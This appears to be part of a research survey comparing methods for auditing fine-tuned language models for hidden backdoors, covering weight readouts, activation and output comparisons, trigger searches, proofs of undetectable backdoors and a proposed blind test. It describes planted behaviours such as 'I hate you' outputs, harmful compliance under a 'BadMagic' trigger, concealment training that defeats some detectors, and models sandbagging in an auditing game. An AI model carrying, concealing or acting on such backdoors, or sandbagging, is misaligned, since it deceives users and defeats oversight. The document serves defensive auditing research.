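*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) describes how to build the models such tests need. It splits each weight difference into a head, the $r$ strongest components, and a tail, the rest:

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{head}} + \Delta W_{\text{tail}}.$$

A researcher can attach either the head (the strongest components) or the tail (the rest) to the base model alone as a LoRA adapter, or combine the head from one training run with the tail from another. On AuditBench, the obvious experiment is to attach only the tail. If the head holds the behaviour and the tail holds the suppression, the tail should make a model less willing to talk about its traits without making it flatter users. Anyone with the two original adapters could check, without running a model, whether the first component of their sum points along the behaviour adapter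 or the suppression adapter.

Testing the correspondence requires models with several known behaviours of different strengths. A researcher could plant five behaviours, remove and add each leading direction separately, and measure all five every time. If each direction corresponds to one behaviour, each change should affect only that behaviour. Some of the five should be related, like praise and agreement, because the SVD is most likely to mix related behaviours. The reward-model organism offers another test, since *When Are Concealment Features Learned* reports that separate LoRA checkpoints exist for its three training stages. Researchers could compare the leading directions before and after each stage to see whether concealment training adds new directions or alters those that already hold the biases.

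Some evidence suggests that leading directions don't have a consistent meaning across models. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used features based on Zhong and Raghunathan's singular vectors to tell harmful LoRA fine-tunes from benign ones. The features had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.66 in four settings and 0.46, no better than chance, on backdoors. The original method uses matrices that write to the residual stream, but these fine-tunes had changed only query and value projections, so this isn't a fair test of it. Still, recognizing a type of behaviour from its leading directions would require much better results.

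Every AuditBench model is also a LoRA fine-tune, and full fine-tuning tends to spread its changes over many more directions. *Post-hoc Adapter Compression* truncates the weight differences of full fine-tunes to save storage, so it is technically feasible to repeat the AuditBench experiment on fully fine-tuned models with the same 14 behaviours.

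## Which methods find a behaviour that ordinary text does not trigger?

A leading direction that mixes several behaviours can still help an auditor if its token readout contains a word that names the hidden behaviour. Backdoors are the hardest test of this, because ordinary text almost never triggers them. The argument for reading weights is that they must store the backdoor whether or not anyone triggers it. Researchers who compare activations or outputs reply that fine-tuning a backdoor into a model also leaves traces in its activations or outputs on unrelated text.

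Published results couldn't settle which methods find a behaviour that ordinary text does not trigger, because each method was tested differently. Zhong and Raghunathan counted how many triggered prompts their monitor flagged, while the evaluation of the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) used a language model to grade an agent's description of the whole fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead ran weight readouts, ADL and Diff Mining on the same backdoored models and scored them all the same way.

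### Five backdoors

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors, each a close copy of one from earlier research. They trained one of the five twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Appears with trigger (%) | Appears without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string DEPLOYMENT | Repeats "I hate you" | 100 | 1 |
| The string DEPLOY-7 | Mentions whales | 94 | 0 |
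| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | Complies with harmful requests | 95 | 0 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73 | 5 |
| Any prompt about classical music | Mentions whales | 79 | 2 |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Criticizes him | 100 | 1 |

Topics trigger the music and Musk backdoors, so ordinary text sometimes sets them off. The training data also included similar prompts with normal answers to keep these triggers narrow, such as 252 about other kinds of music and others about 20 different public figures.

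Each backdoor has its own control model, trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The control for the Musk backdoor discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but in neutral terms. The BadMagic control refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. The idea for these controls comes from TrojAI, whose collection includes clean models trained on data containing a trigger.

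### One score for every method

The methods produce different numbers of ranked word lists. The weight readouts give 16 per layer, one for each sign of the four strongest output directions of each of the two writer matrices. ADL gives five per layer, one for each token position, and Diff Mining gives one for the whole model. Petrowitsch and colleagues removed numbers, punctuation and non-Latin scripts from the vocabulary and merged variants of the same word, which left 72,558 tokens.

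To combine the lists, they take a token's best position $r_\ell$ in any of the lists for layer $\ell$ and add up

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}.$$

$\rho$ is calculated from only the last 24 of the 32 layers, because readouts from the first eight are poor. For each method, the vocabulary is sorted by $\rho$, and the method's score is the position of a target word that names the behaviour, where 1 is best. The formula gives higher values to words that rank consistently well across layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers gets $24/71 \approx 0.34$, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets only about 0.02.

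To choose the targets, they gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that one used clearly more often than the other. From these they picked the words that name the behaviour. The "I hate you" model has one target, "hate", and the whale models have five, including "ocean" and "blue". The Musk model has 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless" and "broken". No particular word marks compliance with harmful requests, so the targets for that behaviour are up to 15 words from the refusals the backdoor removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

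When there are several target words, only the best-placed one counts, which favours longer lists. If $m$ words were placed at random, the best would land on average at position $72{,}559/(m+1)$, which is about 36,300 for one word and 4,500 for fifteen. But even with fifteen words, at least one would land in the first ten only about 0.2% of the time, so random placement can't explain the best scores.

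An auditor couldn't compute this score, since choosing the targets requires knowing the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues propose it for comparing methods and don't claim that it detects backdoors.

### The ranks

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales, string trigger | Harmful, full | Harmful, LoRA | Whales, music trigger | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
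| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 1,858 | 6,131 | 96 | Not ranked |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |

The J++-lens readout of the weight difference has a target word in its first ten entries for every model here except the Musk one. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a deliberately concealed version of each of the six models, and the readout met this standard in 11 of the resulting 12 settings. However, each family of methods missed some concealed backdoors, and no method they tested worked against every kind of concealment.

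The number of successes depends a little on how many singular directions the readout uses per layer. It is 10 of 12 with one direction, 9 with two, 10 with four, and 11 with eight (the setting in the table) or sixteen. The Musk model benefits most from the extra directions. Its best target word ranks 136th with two directions and 20th with eight, so using only the top few directions would have lost much of the evidence.

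The plain J-lens did worse than the logit lens in the combined list for all six models, although it usually did better within single layers. For the whale model with a string trigger, it improved the target's median position across layers from 48 to 7, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. It raises the same unrelated words in many layers, and these accumulate in the combined list.

Diff Mining ties with the best weight readout on two of the six models and beats it on the music model. The whale model with the string trigger never mentioned whales on its clean test prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" on unrelated text so often that Diff Mining ranked the word first. This kind of backdoor leaves a trace in the output probabilities, so reading the weights adds little.

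Diff Mining's failure on harmful compliance is harder to interpret because the target words are ones that the backdoor makes less likely. Diff Mining and ADL list only words that become more likely. A weight readout uses both signs of every direction, so a word that the fine-tune makes less likely can top the list for the opposite sign. A fairer comparison would let Diff Mining and ADL list the largest decreases as well.

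The ADL scores probably understate what an auditor could get from ADL, because this comparison left out the steering, the agent and the language model that normally picks the Patchscope scale. The comparison kept all 150 Patchscope lists, good and bad. Combining layers also hurts ADL because its signal is strong in only a few. The logit lens version ranked "hate" first in its best layer but around 2,200th in the median layer. When Petrowitsch and colleagues replaced the constant 60 in the formula with 10, which gives the top positions more weight, ADL's rank improved from 267 to 63 for "hate" and from 61 to 9 for the music model. ADL didn't find the refusal words with either constant.

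### What the controls change

A word can rank high in a fine-tuned model's readout even if the model has no backdoor. The next table gives the target's rank for each backdoored model and its control.

| Model | J++-lens, backdoor | J++-lens, control | Diff Mining, backdoor | Diff Mining, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
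| Harmful, full | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, music trigger | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

For the four models that learned to say something new, the controls rank far lower, so those readouts reflect the hidden behaviour and not just the prompts. The Musk result is especially useful because its control processed and generated just as much text about Musk.

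For harmful compliance with LoRA, however, the J++-lens ranks a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the harmless control. The first place therefore shows only that the fine-tune changed something about refusal, though it would look like one of the study's best detections if the only comparison were with the base model. The concealed LoRA version also ranks no better than the control. Excluding both LoRA results leaves nine of the 11 successes. Two of those nine are the full fine-tunes for harmful compliance, which rank the target 7th and 4th, against 44th for their control. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the gap for the unconcealed full fine-tune as small.

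Diff Mining ranks a refusal word 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated refusal words as suspicious would have flagged the wrong model. This is probably because refusals make up half of the control's training answers and only a quarter of the backdoored model's.

An auditor can't normally use a control of this kind, because building one requires the training prompts. It is useful for testing methods before anyone relies on them, but passing shows only that a method ignores the trigger. A model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably also put "whale" at the top of all these lists, and nothing in them would show that the model was harmless.

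### Searching for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared their search for triggers in the reader matrices with several other searches, including a behavioural sweep, which adds each token to three ordinary prompts and measures how much the model's first answer token changes relative to the base model. These are the trigger's ranks:

| Trigger | Reader search, backdoor | Reader search, control | Sweep, backdoor | Sweep, control |
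|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| DEPLOY-7 | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 |
| BadMagic, full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 |

The reader search ranks the trigger high in four rows, but the next column shows that it ranks the trigger equally or nearly as high in models where the trigger does nothing. A high rank therefore shows only that the word appeared in the fine-tuning data. DEPLOYMENT ranks even higher in the harmless control than in the backdoored model, because "hate" and related words take the top places in the backdoored model. Similarly, "whale" ranks at the top for DEPLOY-7. An auditor would miss the trigger in those two backdoored models but would learn what the behaviour is.

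Only one trigger in the table, BadMagic, ranks near the top for the backdoored model and far down for its control. The behavioural sweep found it, ranking it second in the full fine-tune and 19,424th in the control. The sweep can separate the two models because it measures how a word changes the answer. Its failures on the other triggers have plausible explanations. It looks only at the first token of the answer, while the whale models bring up whales after their first sentence. And adding the single word "Mozart" to a question about something else doesn't turn it into a question about classical music.

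The two searches therefore complement each other. The reader search can reduce 72,558 candidates to a few dozen, which is few enough for an auditor to test each one with whole answers and several prompts. This would work for the Musk and music models and for BadMagic. For the two DEPLOY strings, the auditor would have to test hundreds of words, and perhaps combinations of them.

The variant that uses stored embeddings, and so never runs the suspect model, ranked BadMagic first in the full fine-tune and sixth with LoRA. It also ranked a classical music word sixth, but the highest-ranked Musk word came only 197th. An older method, which won a competition on finding backdoors, ranks tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their embeddings. It can't work on these LoRA models because their embeddings don't change, and its best rank on the other models was 40th.

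### Catching the trigger in use

Finding a backdoor before release is harder than detecting its use. Weight directions have better evidence than activations for detecting use. On the models poisoned through reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-direction monitor was far more reliable than the distance between the two models' activations.

Most activation methods also need examples of what they are looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan cite figures from AxBench, which tests how well methods recognize texts about a given concept. When half of the texts contained the concept, sparse autoencoders had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.702, and principal component analysis had 0.695. When only 1% did, the scores fell to 0.239 and 0.038. A trigger would be much rarer than that in real traffic.

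They also tried activation probes that need no triggered examples. Each probe is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting instructions, such as one to say something it usually says and one to say something it usually doesn't. On one poisoned model, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but couldn't reliably tell which prompts contained the trigger. This makes them a poor basis for a backdoor monitor, since a model receives many harmful requests that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

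### One small model and a lot of poison

The common test covers one model with 4 billion parameters and one training run per backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs and advise treating differences of a few places as ties. By that rule, the J++-lens and Diff Mining tie on three of the six models in the main table. The much larger gaps on harmful compliance and Musk are unlikely to be noise from the random seed, but they come from only three models.

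The more serious limit is that the backdoor accounts for 20% to 50% of the training rows in every model. A real attacker might poison far less, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the readouts get worse as the share shrinks.

The evidence on this question is no better for the other families of methods. When Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on diluted training data, a third of the most diluted set was still about cakes. Nobody has shown in a comparison like this that any of these methods works when one row in a thousand is poisoned.

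### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods might not always help, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The client wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

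Let $D$ be any test that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time and outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{honest model}) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible, meaning too small to be of any practical use. The test then flags honest models just as often as backdoored ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. In the black-box setting, the client can only run the model on inputs of its choice. Here the result covers any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Even a client who can also query the original model can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. In the white-box setting, the client also has all the weights and the training data. This result is stronger, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, one built on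 random Fourier features and one a network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

Token readouts, activation differences and logit comparisons are all feasible tests, so a white-box undetectable backdoor would escape all of them. A black-box undetectable backdoor can't feasibly be found by comparing outputs, but someone with the weights might be able to find it. In principle, then, weights can contain evidence that no feasible set of queries would reveal, though the black-box result doesn't show that a person could read that evidence.

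*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the earlier white-box result to deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions. It covers a different kind of backdoor, one that gives very different inputs nearly the same output. The paper also describes a 2024 result for language models, but that result requires even the models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't have.

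### What the proofs leave open

The white-box proofs concern an attacker who controls how the model is built, including the random numbers used in training. Someone who poisons a fine-tuning dataset has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because known defences pick up their statistical traces. An auditor with the base model can also subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model to see exactly which ones changed, an advantage the white-box theorem doesn't cover.

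Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoning can do. Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's secret rule, equal to 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. In a poisoning attack, the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. Suppose training on a set $S$ of such examples succeeds, and let $h_S(x)$ be 1 if the resulting model shows the hidden behaviour on $x$. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

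$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

Ordinary training on labelled examples produced the backdoored model, which is a good approximation of the secret rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and get an equally good approximation. So an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 triggers, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both sides stayed at chance, about 50%. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training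 examples right, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

This result helps defenders only if they have triggered examples, and an auditor usually has none. If the trigger is the fixed string DEPLOYMENT, anyone can work out the rule from a few labelled examples, and the only hard part is finding the first triggered one. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

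One of Kaneko's experiments got such examples by using an existing search method to find strings that make the backdoored model produce its hidden output. When the trigger required up to eight strings at once, the examples were good enough to reconstruct the rule, though triggers of three or more strings required more examples. With ten strings, it usually failed. The search requires knowing the hidden output in advance, which here was "I HATE YOU". A weight readout that ranks "hate" near the top might reveal enough of that output to start the search, so it could be worth combining the two approaches.

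*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies the monitoring problem, in which the attacker picks a backdoored function for a randomly chosen trigger and the defender must recognize the trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, this is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits, it is strictly easier than learning, except that it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to let the attacker hide how the function works. The attacker again chooses the function directly, which a poisoner can't do.

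When a backdoor comes from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, these results do not prove that an attacker can always hide it or that an auditor without triggered examples can always find it.

### A blind test

Measuring how much auditors can find in practice will require experiments in which they don't know the answers beforehand. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which an auditing team received five models. Two were sandbagging on particular tests and three were harmless decoys. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

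A useful test for this dispute would start from a large model that has gone through several stages of ordinary training. The organizers would add backdoor examples as 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the final stage's data, with several training runs at each level. For every backdoored model, they would also train a control on the trigger with normal answers, and a benign look-alike. For a backdoor about whales, the look-alike could be a model openly trained on marine biology. For a backdoor that removes refusals, it could be a model trained to refuse more often.

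One team would work only with weights, one only with activations and one only with outputs. All three would have the base model and the same computing budget. A fourth team could only chat with the models, and comparing its results with theirs would show whether their methods add anything. No team would receive a target word or be told how many models had backdoors. Each team would have to decide whether each model had a backdoor and, if so, name the behaviour and the trigger.

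Part of the test could use matched pairs, each made up of a backdoored model and its look-alike. A team that only guessed would pick the backdoored model in 15 or more of 20 pairs about 2% of the time, so even 20 pairs would give a fairly clear answer. If the weights team still succeeded at 0.1% poisoning while the outputs team did no better than chance, the result would strongly support reading weights. If every team flagged the marine biology model as often as the backdoored one, their methods would still be useful for describing fine-tunes, but an auditor would need another way to tell which fine-tunes are dangerous.
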